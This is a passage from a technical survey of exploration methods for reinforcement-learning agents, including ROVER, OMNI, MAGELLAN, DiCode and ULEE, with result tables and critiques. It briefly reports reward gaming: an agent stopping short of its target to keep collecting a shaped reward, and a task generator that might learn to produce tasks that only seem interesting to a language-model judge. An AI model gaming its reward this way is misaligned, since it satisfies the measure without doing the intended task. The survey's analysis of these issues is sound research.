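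None of these environments includes a deliberate distraction like the noisy television. Plain prediction error might have ranked lower if they had.

### When more rehearsal makes adaptation worse

An agent with a world model can rehearse a task in imagination before trying it for real. Keller and colleagues varied the amount of rehearsal and averaged the results over seven of the best exploration rewards. For the walker with images, increasing rehearsal from 5,000 to 50,000 and then 500,000 updates steadily improved both the zero-shot score and the score after practice.

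In Craftax, the zero-shot score rose until 50,000 updates, but the score after practice fell. With 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score did not improve further, and the score after practice fell substantially.

The likely reason is that the world model is accurate only for familiar situations. Suppose it predicts gathering wood well but has hardly any data on making a stone pickaxe. After a little rehearsal, the policy has learned to gather wood but still tries other actions, whereas more rehearsal makes it stick to whatever earned the most reward in imagination. When practice begins, the heavily rehearsed policy keeps gathering wood, so the agent collects little of the new experience that would improve the model. Keller and colleagues propose a similar explanation but didn't measure whether heavily rehearsed policies explored less.

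The agents with 500,000 updates also differed in that their task policies had trained throughout the self-directed phase, while the world model was still changing. The other agents' policies started fresh with the finished model. This difference doesn't affect the fall between 5,000 and 50,000 updates, so that fall is clearer evidence that rehearsal can do harm.

As with Plan2Explore, the curiosity reward no longer guided the agents once they had a task. After that, the only variety in their behaviour was what the task policy happened to retain. An agent with a drive to gain information might have explored to fill gaps in its model.

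### ROVER: keeping the habit of going everywhere

Labelling stored experience with a new reward requires someone to know the reward for each past step. Like Bagot, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) object that this is often unrealistic, in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*. The agent then needs a policy that is likely to come across the reward.

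Curious agents often end up with poor policies for this purpose. They explore a region until it becomes familiar and then leave for another. By the end, their stored data may cover the whole environment, but the final policy visits only the last region they found interesting.

ROVER, the method that Pratticò and colleagues propose, instead trains a single policy to cover the whole environment. In the simplest case, it minimises

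$$J(\pi) = \sum_x d^\pi(x)^2,$$

where $d^\pi(x)$ is the share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends in state $x$, with earlier steps counting more. An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms scores $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, the lowest possible value. One that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others scores 0.52. For images, ROVER uses a version of the formula in which time spent in similar states also counts as repetition.

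ROVER uses a learned world model to calculate $J$ for policies it hasn't tried. In places where it has no data, the model predicts values close to zero, as if the agent had vanished, so time spent there adds almost nothing to $J$. The policy therefore heads for unexplored places and can lose the ability to reach places it had learned to reach. Pratticò and colleagues fixed this by adding an imaginary *sink state*, which receives all the time that the data can't account for. This adds a penalty of $\varepsilon^2 m^2$ to $J$, where $m$ is the share of time in the sink and $\varepsilon$ is a setting. If $m$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.04 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.36 when $\varepsilon = 3$, so a higher setting makes the agent more cautious.

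The table compares ROVER with other methods in a U-shaped maze after 250,000 steps of training. It shows the percentage of the maze that each method's final policy covered in 50 attempts.

| Method | From images | From position and velocity |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81% | 83% |
| Random actions | 76% | 76% |
| APT with ICM features (entropy) | 65% | 65% |
| SMM (entropy) | 25% | 60% |
| RND (curiosity) | 24% | 48% |
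| CIC (competency) | 20% | 82% |
| MAXENT (entropy) | 17% | 20% |

Almost every method other than ROVER covered less of the maze than random actions did, which supports the claim that good explorers can end up with narrow policies. ROVER led random actions by only 5 to 7 percentage points, while the coverage of random actions varied by about 12 points between runs. In the version with positions and velocities, the designers also set ROVER to spread out over positions and ignore velocity, which matched what the test measured.

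Pratticò and colleagues then had the agents find a goal in a small grid world with two rooms. Agents that started with ROVER's policy learned to reach the goal faster than agents that started from scratch or with another method's policy. When the researchers instead gave a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal, ROVER's policy no longer helped agents that could read their state directly, because the reward guided them from the start and they didn't need to search.

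The stored data was useful too, but how useful depended on the learning algorithm. In a row of rooms with the goal in the fifth, the researchers trained new agents on each method's data without further exploration. With CQL, an algorithm designed for stored data, only ROVER's data led to success. With DDPG, which isn't, CIC's data gave better average results on distant goals, though the results varied so much that this could be chance. ROVER's data included many complete routes from the start, while CIC's visits were spread more evenly.

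RND looks strong in Keller and colleagues' comparison and weak in the maze test. The two differ in their environments and in what the agent keeps after exploring. Keller and colleagues discarded the exploration policy and kept the world model and data, which benefit from everything the agent saw during exploration, whereas the maze test kept only the policy. A curiosity reward like RND may be a good choice when the agent's owner can label old experience with rewards. An agent that must find the reward by itself needs a policy that still covers the environment when exploration ends.

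So far, the evidence for ROVER comes from small mazes with four possible actions. Its policy keeps returning to rooms where the agent has nothing left to learn, because a future reward might be in any of them. Its success in these mazes therefore doesn't depend on a search for information.

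## Letting a language model judge which goals are interesting: OMNI and its successors

ROVER prepares for an unknown reward by returning to every room, which is practical only when there are few rooms. An agent that can set itself any task has unlimited tasks to choose from. Choosing by learning progress rules out tasks that the agent has mastered or can't yet do, but it still leaves too many. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Each new arrangement is learnable, so the agent keeps making progress and never moves on.

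OMNI's remedy is a second filter, a language model prompted to predict which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. It uses a language model because these models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, some of it about what people find worthwhile or dull.

### From success rates to practice

OMNI tests the agent on its whole list of tasks at regular intervals and converts the results into a weight for each task. The first step allows for luck. If random actions complete a task with probability $p_0$ and the agent completes it with probability $p$, the corrected success rate is

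$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.4$, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time gets 0, and one that succeeds 70% of the time gets 0.5.

OMNI then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate. After each test, the fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the new result, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. While the agent is improving, the fast average is higher than the slow one, so OMNI uses the gap between them to measure learning progress. It takes the absolute value of the gap, as CURIOUS did, to counter forgetting.

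Before comparing the averages, OMNI passes each of them through the function

$$f(p) = \frac{0.9p}{0.8p + 0.1},$$

which magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes a rise of 0.19, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 becomes one of less than 0.015. Practice therefore goes mainly to tasks that the agent has only begun to learn. This is also why the correction for luck matters. Without it, a task that random actions often complete would start where the function is nearly flat, and the agent would neglect it.

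The language model then sorts the tasks:

1. OMNI puts the task with the highest success rate on a list of interesting tasks.
2. The language model reads this list as things the agent already does well, and marks which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison.
3. OMNI adds the most successful task that is still unsorted to the interesting list and asks again, until no tasks remain.

If the agent is best at collecting wood, the model should mark "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring, and might next add "place table" to the interesting tasks. OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If placing a table and collecting two pieces of wood show equal learning progress, the agent practises placing the table a thousand times as often.

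### Fifteen interesting tasks in Crafter

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They removed hunger and enemies so the agent could concentrate on gathering and crafting, and wrote a list of 1,128 tasks. Fifteen were interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. Ninety were boring repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. The other 1,023 represented tasks far beyond the agent's ability, and the researchers assumed the agent always failed them. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever it completed the task it was practising.

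The table shows medians over ten runs of 100 million steps. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| Choice of tasks | Success on interesting tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (every task equally likely) | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 52% | 9 | 55 |
| OMNI | 78% | 14 | 82 |

Uniform choice is a weak control because it spent 91% of its attempts on tasks that could not be completed. The comparison between OMNI and learning progress alone is more informative, and it shows that adding the language model raised success on interesting tasks by half.

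Although OMNI's agents seldom practised the boring tasks, they also learned more of them, about 68 compared with 46 for agents trained with learning progress alone. This is probably because the harder tasks require an agent to gather the same material several times. The result on boring tasks is the closest the experiment comes to testing new goals. The researchers wrote the whole list of tasks, the agents trained and were tested on that same list, and the game's rules determined what counted as success.

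### How much the language model's judgement added

The researchers also decided what counted as "boring" and included examples of it in the prompt. For GPT-3, the model used in Crafter, the prompt contained three worked examples, each marking a task the agent could already do as uninteresting in any quantity. GPT-3 therefore didn't have to infer that people find repetition dull.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with an "oracle", a hand-written rule that gave full weight to the 15 interesting tasks and a weight of 0.001 to all others. The two performed almost equally well. The researchers take this as a sign that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting. It may show only that GPT-3 could apply their rule after seeing examples of it.

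One control used a simpler program, a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers. The model grouped the task names, and any task in the same group as a known task counted as boring. When the boring tasks were numerical repeats, this method worked as well as GPT-3.

GPT-3 did better than the embedding model when the researchers added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The embedding model tended to treat these tasks as new because their names were long and unusual, while GPT-3 marked them as uninteresting if the agent could already do both parts and so had little left to learn. In these shorter runs of 30 million steps, OMNI reached 59% success on the interesting tasks, compared with 62% for the oracle and 40% for learning progress alone. These results are better evidence that the language model contributes some judgement.

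Another test used synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 marked these as boring, as most people would. But the agent received each task as a set of arbitrary word codes, so it couldn't tell that two tasks meant the same thing and had to learn each version separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress, while the oracle, which counted the synonyms as interesting, learned 389. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent knew no language, OMNI learned 393. The language model's judgement was useful once it had this information, but people had to notice the problem first.

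### From a grid world to a kitchen

In BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow instructions like "pick up a ball, then open a door", the list had 1,364 sequences of up to five instructions. Agents learned 1 task when tasks were chosen uniformly, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI. Even OMNI's agents averaged less than 1% success over the whole list, because most tasks were too hard for any of the agents.

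The third environment, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, had no fixed list of tasks. Given the tasks the agent could and couldn't do, GPT-4 proposed three new ones and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. This version is closer to an autotelic agent, since the system produces both the goals and the signal of success. The designers still supplied the object names, the properties the code could check and a prompt asking for learnable and interesting tasks. After 1 million steps, OMNI's agents had learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%. Agents using learning progress on randomly generated tasks had learned 2, and agents using uniform choice had learned none.

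Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on tasks it had already sampled, so these agents were effectively tested on different tasks. GPT-4 could propose something as easy as finding the coffee machine, while the random tasks could require up to ten conditions in sequence, such as breaking an egg and then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 can set tasks of a suitable difficulty, but not that OMNI's agent would do better at a task somebody else chose. The experiment also had no control in which GPT-4 proposed learnable tasks without being asked for interesting ones, so the benefit of asking for interesting tasks is unclear.

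### Human interest or information?

OMNI follows human taste by design. Zhang and colleagues argue that every attempt to define interestingness with a formula has produced agents that satisfy the formula without doing anything interesting, for example by generating many solutions that differ only superficially. People often sense that a skill will be useful long before they know what for, as children do when they play. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* similarly points out that people inherit many of their goals from their culture through language.

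This is a reasonable position if the agent's later tasks will come from people. The BabyAI prompt even specifies skills that would prepare the agent for things "someone might ask it to perform". But it makes OMNI poor evidence for an information drive. OMNI weights each task by its learning progress multiplied by a factor based on the language model's judgment, and a factor of 0.001 practically rules the task out. In the synonym test, this kept the agent away from tasks it could still learn from.

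Zhang and colleagues also expect the language model's judgement to fail if a system optimises against it. A task generator trained to maximise the model's ratings might learn to produce tasks that only seem interesting. They suggest updating the model with human feedback, which would tie exploration more closely to human values.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that OMNI works in practice but question how far it will generalise. People and artificial learners have different knowledge and learn in different ways, so what teaches a person something may not teach an agent anything. They add that current language models have no special insight into what they themselves could still learn.

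Under their own criterion, *compression progress*, an observation is interesting if it lets the learner describe everything it has seen in fewer bits, including the bits needed to describe the learner's model. For example, a record of a thousand drawer positions becomes much shorter once the learner discovers that each tug moves the drawer by two centimetres. Random noise can't be compressed, so this criterion avoids the noisy-television problem.

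But a learner can measure compression progress only after doing the work, and an agent choosing its next task needs a forecast. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove a result about when past progress predicts more. Suppose the last improvement came from a model of $m$ bits, and no model between there and $t$ bits gives a further improvement. Under two general assumptions about what kinds of data the world produces, the probability that a larger model will help is roughly

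$$2^{-(t - m)},$$

leaving aside a correction that depends on the length of the data. Ten bits without progress would reduce the probability to about 1 in 1,000. The size of earlier improvements hardly matters, which is awkward for methods like OMNI that favour the tasks with the largest recent gains. However, the proof concerns ideal learners whose running times mostly exceed anything physically possible, and the experiments use simple computing systems, not agents.

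### MAGELLAN: predicting learning progress

OMNI measures learning progress by repeatedly testing every task, which becomes impractical when the list is long. Testing 25,000 goals ten times each takes 250,000 episodes. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this testing with a prediction. Its agent is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to act in a text-based world. A second copy of the same model takes a goal and the starting scene as input and predicts the probability that the agent will succeed. This copy learns from the outcomes of the agent's recent attempts.

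MAGELLAN also stores earlier versions of the predictor. Its estimate of learning progress on a goal $g$ is

$$|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|,$$

where $C$ is the predicted probability of success. If the current version predicts 0.6 and the earlier one predicted 0.2, the estimate is 0.4. The agent may never have tried this particular goal. When it learns to grow carrots, the predictor can raise its estimate for tomatoes too, because the language model represents the two goals similarly.

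Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text version of the world that IMAGINE explored. To grow a lion, the agent must water a plant, feed the plant to a herbivore and feed the herbivore to the lion. The researchers sampled about 25,000 combinations of instructions and scenes, of which 80% were impossible, often because an ingredient was missing. Only 0.1% involved growing carnivores.

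After 500,000 episodes, agents using MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goals. Neither agents that tracked progress separately for each goal nor agents that chose goals uniformly ever mastered the carnivore goals. Agents given expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than those using MAGELLAN, but the researchers had put all the impossible goals in a single group.

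The researchers also checked how well each method predicted the agent's success on goals they had held back. The table shows the average error, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

| Held-out goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Groups defined by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
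| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The method that keeps separate records has no information about a new goal, so it always predicted failure. It was right about carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN overestimated how well its agents would do on new carnivore goals.

Gaven and colleagues tested learning as well as prediction. Partway through training, they replaced all the goals with held-out ones and trained for another 50,000 episodes. When the swap came while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as promising and did about as well as the method with expert-defined groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal at the time of the swap, MAGELLAN had no advantage, since there was no progress to generalise from. The new goals came from the same categories as the old ones, so these tests don't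 show how the agent would handle a new kind of task.

MAGELLAN follows the agent's own learning more closely than OMNI does. It uses the language model's knowledge to judge which goals are alike, rather than which are worthwhile, and corrects that knowledge with the agent's results. This correction is essential, because when the researchers froze the language model and trained only a small network on top of it, the agents got no further than growing plants. But MAGELLAN would not stop an agent from practising endless trivial variants as long as the agent kept improving at them.

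### Writing whole environments in code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to create the environment as well as the task. One model proposes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another writes a program that builds the bridge in a physics simulator, rewards progress and checks for success. A filter then compares the task with similar ones in an archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. If the agent fails to learn a task, a language model can rewrite the environment to make the task easier. People supplied the simulator, the robot, three starting tasks and the prompts.

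In one run, a simulated wheeled robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1. The program made some new tasks by combining ones the robot had already learned. For example, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the next bridge the program made had both. But when 50 people judged the robot's attempts, they agreed with the automatic success checks only 72.7% of the time, so the number of tasks learned is uncertain.

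Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version without the request for interesting tasks. The full system scored higher on a count of tasks that the robot had learned and that a language model rated as interesting. This result is partly circular, because the full system had already used a language model to select interesting tasks. The full system also produced a wider variety of task descriptions and code. This evidence is more independent, but in those runs the researchers didn't train the robot and assumed that it succeeded at every task.

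A separate robot policy learned each task, starting from the policy for the most similar earlier task. Faldor and colleagues state that they provide no evidence that these policies generalise. *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one agent on all its goals. A language model writes each goal as a reward function, taking into account how learnable and difficult it should be, and the agent chooses among the goals by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of the goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC. This result does not show whether the agent became better at anything people wanted it to do.

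### A test on new Craftax worlds

The best held-out results come from a successor that makes the agent less independent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) introduces DiCode, which trains agents for Craftax. A language model writes practice levels that change the starting position, the rules and the goal. For example, one level might give the agent iron and a furnace so it can practise making armour, and a later level might remove them. The agent receives Craftax's own rewards throughout, plus a bonus for completing each level's goal, and spends 20% of its steps in the ordinary game. DiCode therefore tests self-generated practice for a known task, without a self-directed phase.

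Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds after 2 billion steps. The figures for DiCode and plain training are averages over eight runs, and the others are averages over five.

| Training method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 |
| DiCode, building on randomly chosen earlier levels | 46.44 |
| DiCode, language model chooses only the goals | 42.82 |
| Ordinary Craftax, no practice levels | 41.59 |
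| DiCode, language model knows nothing about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes, which the alternatives never did. Most of the gain came from changing the worlds. Choosing goals, which is all that OMNI does in Crafter, added little over ordinary training. Using a more capable language model, with 235 billion parameters instead of 30 billion, raised the score from 44.38 to 48.55.

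The last row of the table supports Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection. Given only a description of the game, the language model had to rely on general knowledge of what makes good practice, and its levels helped the agent no more than having none. It needed the agent's results, the earlier levels or both. Mitsides and colleagues removed both at once, so it's unclear which mattered more.

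## ULEE: learning how to explore by pursuing self-imposed goals

ULEE (Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration), which Pappalardo presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, prepares an agent for tasks that nobody describes to it, whereas DiCode's agents practised for a known game. The agent must try things to discover what earns a reward, then repeat what worked. In training, one part of ULEE chooses a goal and another has to find out what it is.

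### Learning to search first

ULEE relies on *meta-learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so it can learn a new one quickly. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, divide the main methods into two families. One trains starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. The other gives the policy a memory so it can adapt without changing its weights.

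*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a simple version with memory. The agent spends several episodes in the same environment, and its memory is cleared only when it moves to a new one. Training maximises the total reward over all episodes in the same environment.

Suppose a reward lies behind one of four doors, and the agent can open one door per episode. An agent that picks doors at random will find the reward an average of 1.25 times in five episodes. An agent that tries a new door each time until it finds the reward, then keeps returning to that door, will average 3.5. Training on the five-episode total therefore favours an agent that searches first and then uses what it found, even though searching itself earns no reward.

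Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes with a hidden target. In its best training run, the agent took 52 steps on average to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again.

Training over several episodes can also help with unfamiliar kinds of task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents on four kinds of chore in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and then tested them on two others. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 58% and 36% of the time on the new chores, while agents trained over several episodes succeeded 81% and 50% of the time.

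In these experiments, people supplied the practice tasks. An autotelic agent would have to supply its own.

### DIAYN's skills as practice tasks

The first attempts to generate practice tasks for meta-learning used DIAYN, which rewards an agent for skills a classifier can tell apart. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) based the classifier on states instead of actions, so gripping a cup harder without moving it doesn't count as a new skill. They also rewarded the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. This pushes the skills apart, because if two skills visited nearby states, a random action in one could lead to a state that looks like the other.

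With no other reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. To use DIAYN on a new task, people can try every skill, keep the one that scores highest and train it further. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies and found that it was faster than training from scratch.

In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) turned each DIAYN skill into a practice task. They discarded DIAYN's policy and used its classifier's output for each skill as a reward function. They then used MAML, a meta-learning algorithm, to search for starting weights from which the agent could quickly learn to maximize any of these rewards.

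The resulting agents learned new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, from the best DIAYN skill or from a policy trained to seek novelty. The tasks were moving a point to a target, running at a set speed and walking a four-legged robot to a target. For the point and the four-legged robot, training on rewards from a classifier with random weights also sped up learning. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from practice in adapting to *some* varied set of rewards, although DIAYN's rewards generally worked better.

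Gupta and colleagues also explain why practice goals should be spread evenly when the test is unknown. A policy that ends an episode at goal $g$ with probability $\rho(g)$ takes an average of $1/\rho(g)$ episodes to find that goal. With four goals, a policy that visits them equally takes an average of four episodes to find any particular one, while a policy that spends 70% of its visits on one goal and 10% on each of the others takes ten to find a particular one of the others. Equal visits therefore give the shortest average search in the worst case.

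The argument assumes that the environment has no randomness and that the agent can't remember where it has already looked. With memory, the agent in the four-door example needs only 2.5 episodes on average. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves a related result for skills like DIAYN's. Under one model of adaptation, these skills provide the best starting point for the worst-case reward, but they don't include the best behaviour for every possible reward.

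In Gupta and colleagues' system, the practice tasks stay the same while the agent improves. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes CARML, a system in which the tasks change. CARML sorts the agent's past behaviour into groups, makes a reward function from each group, trains a policy with memory on these rewards, and then sorts the new behaviour.

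In one test, an agent that saw only camera images had to reach an object in a room. It had four episodes, 200 steps in all, and no further training. It succeeded up to 71% of the time in a familiar room, and up to 59% when the room's contents changed and the target was an object it had never seen. Agents that learned a single target from scratch needed more than 100 times as many steps to do as well.

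The test reward rose as the agent approached the object, which made the target easier to find. But the agent sometimes stopped just short of the object to keep collecting this reward, which showed a mismatch between the test reward and the practice tasks. Jabri and colleagues expect some gap between self-made tasks and later ones however the tasks are generated, and a larger gap in more complex environments.

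### How ULEE chooses a goal

Pappalardo kept the policy with memory but replaced the skills with explicit goals, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. ULEE repeats the following steps across thousands of simulated environments at once:

1. A *goal-search policy* explores a new environment for two episodes of 256 steps. ULEE records every fifteenth state as a candidate goal, which gives about 34 candidates.
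2. A *difficulty predictor* estimates how hard each candidate would be for the main policy. ULEE picks at random among those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. If there are none, it picks from all the candidates.
3. The main policy spends 5,120 steps in the environment, enough for at least 20 episodes. It isn't told the goal and earns a reward only when it reaches it.
4. ULEE measures how hard the goal turned out to be, and trains the difficulty predictor on this result and other recent ones.
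5. The goal-search policy explores for three more episodes and earns the predicted difficulty of each state it visits as a reward.

The goal-search policy therefore learns to head for states that the main policy would struggle to reach. This alone would produce goals that are much too hard, so the upper limit of 0.9 removes the most extreme ones. Every candidate goal is a state that the goal-search policy has visited, so ULEE largely avoids the impossible goals that IMAGINE and OMNI had to deal with.

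The later tests evaluate only the main policy. It learns to explore because finding hidden goals early earns more reward over the remaining episodes, so its incentive to explore depends on there being a goal to find.

### Difficulty after adaptation

Many earlier methods judged a goal by how well the agent did on it straight away. ULEE instead judges it by how well the agent does after it has had time to search. The difficulty of goal $g$ is

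$$d(g) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=H-K+1}^{H} \text{success}_j(g)\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of episodes in the environment, $K$ is the number of final episodes that count, and $\text{success}_j(g)$ is 1 if the policy reaches the goal in episode $j$ and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many repetitions, though ULEE has only one run to measure. Pappalardo set $K$ to 5.

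Here is an invented example with 20 episodes.

| Goal | Episodes 1–15 | Successes in episodes 16–20 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a ball near the start | Succeeds from episode 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Combine two objects from different rooms | Succeeds once, in episode 12 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Combine four objects in the right order | Never succeeds | 0 | 1 |

ULEE would select the second goal for practice. A measure based on first attempts would give all three goals a difficulty of 1, because the policy fails at each of them in the first episode. That measure would rule out the second goal along with the third, even though the policy can learn the second in the time available.

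A single run can give only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The predictor smooths these out by learning from thousands of goals, so its estimates can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the environment's layout at the start and in the goal state.

Difficulty is simpler to measure than learning progress because it doesn't require comparing the agent with an earlier version of itself. But a goal that depends on a coin toss would always have a difficulty of 0.5, so ULEE could keep choosing it even though the agent's learning progress on it would average zero. The rules in Pappalardo's environments don't cause this problem because they always have the same effect. Pappalardo suggests that future work could use learning progress measured after adaptation instead.

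### Worlds with hidden rules

Pappalardo tested ULEE in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds that Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built for meta-learning. Each world has its own goal and its own rules for how objects change, and the agent sees neither. In one example, the goal is to put a red circle next to a green circle, but there is no red circle at first. The agent has to make one by putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the task becomes impossible until the next episode.

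ULEE's worlds were grids of 13 by 13 squares with four or six rooms, and the agent saw a 5-by-5 area. There were three sets of tasks. In 4Rooms-Trivial, the agent could achieve the goal without using a rule first. In 4Rooms-Small and 6Rooms-Small, it might have to use up to two rules, and there could be up to two misleading rules as well. Each set had a million combinations of goals, rules and objects. Pappalardo held back 100,000 for testing and removed the goals from the rest for the self-directed phase.

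The held-out tasks came from the same generator, so they combined familiar kinds of object and rule in new ways. Everything also started in the same place in every episode of a task, so the agent could repeat a successful route. XLand-MiniGrid normally moves the objects and the agent between episodes.

ULEE's goal-generation system and its check for success had access to the full state, including rooms the agent couldn't see. They needed this access only during the self-directed phase, but a robot practising in a real house would need some other way to detect what had changed in the next room. Pappalardo chose ULEE's settings by watching how well it did on tasks from the training set, so those tasks influenced its design even though the agent never learned from their rewards.

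### Results on new tasks

Given 20 episodes per task, ULEE's policy reached more than twice as many goals as random actions or DIAYN did on all three sets. Its average reward also rose by up to a factor of three between the first episode and the thirtieth. Its weights stayed fixed, so all of this improvement came from memory. The reward for a success falls from nearly 1 if it is immediate to 0.1 at the last step, so the rise reflects both more successes and faster ones.

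The policy still failed most of the harder tasks. On two of the three sets, it earned no reward on 60% of tasks, even in the last ten of 30 episodes. This may be partly because the network's memory covered only about 256 steps, the length of one failed episode, so it would have lost most of the information from earlier attempts.

DIAYN is a fairly weak control. It had ten skills, tried each one twice on a new task and then repeated the best. It wasn't trained to adapt to tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of ULEE's goals from the benefit of meta-learning. Gupta and colleagues' method or CARML would have been a closer match. ULEE also used 25% more steps than DIAYN in the self-directed phase, because its goal-search policy explored in addition to the 5 billion steps that each main policy received.

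Pappalardo's tests of reduced versions of ULEE are more informative about the goals, because these versions kept the same kind of policy and the same multi-episode training. When random actions replaced the goal-search policy, the agent improved over the first few episodes of a new task and then stopped. Also removing the limits on difficulty made the agent practice trivial goals too much. Judging difficulty by first attempts worsened the results too, especially on the harder sets. Choosing goals well therefore mattered even when the agent was already learning how to learn.

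No version trained on ULEE's goals one episode at a time, so the contribution of multi-episode training is less clear. The ALFWorld experiment compared single-episode and multi-episode training, but on tasks that people had designed.

### Further training on the external reward

Pappalardo then trained the policies further on 2,048 of the held-back tasks, this time with rewards. For up to 1 billion steps, the policy that started from ULEE did better than policies that started from DIAYN or from scratch, including one that received an extra reward for novelty. Starting from DIAYN gave only a small advantage, which soon disappeared. On the two harder sets, every policy solved less than 80% of the tasks, and policies that didn't start from ULEE solved at most 60%.

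ULEE's preparation took more than six times as many steps as this training, so it saved steps overall only if an agent trained from scratch would have needed several billion more to catch up. Pappalardo didn't run the comparison that far.

In another test, meta-learning continued on the training tasks with their real goals restored. Throughout these 5 billion steps of training, policies that started from ULEE scored higher on held-back tasks than policies that started from scratch. But the ULEE policies had more than twice as much experience in total, so the result shows that ULEE's practice was useful but doesn't show that it was as good as practice on real tasks.

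### What counts as a goal

In ULEE, a person has to define what counts as a goal by choosing the function $f$ that turns each state into a goal. Pappalardo tried two versions of $f$.

With *object counts*, a goal is a target number of each kind of object on the grid. Picking up a key or turning two objects into one changes the counts, but walking doesn't. With *exact layout*, a goal is a target position for the agent and every object, so walking one square to the left is enough to produce a different goal.

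Pappalardo trained policies with each version on 4Rooms-Small, then tested them on 14 classic MiniGrid tasks with different layouts. The table shows six of these tasks. Each entry gives the average reward after 20 episodes of adaptation, followed by the standard deviation across four training runs.

| Task | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact layout | DIAYN, object counts | DIAYN, exact layout | Random actions |
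|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.75 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.03 |
| UnlockPickUp | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BlockedUnlockPickUp | 0.43 ± 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Empty-8x8 | 0.64 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.72 ± 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Empty-16x16 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.36 | 0.39 ± 0.40 | 0.73 ± 0.42 | 0.05 |
| MemoryS16 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.20 | 0.42 ± 0.18 | 0.22 |

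In Unlock, the agent has to use a key to open a door. The policy that had practised with object counts did this well, while the one that had practised with exact layouts did no better than random actions. In Empty-16x16, where the agent only has to cross an empty room to a target square, the policy that had practised with exact layouts did better on average.

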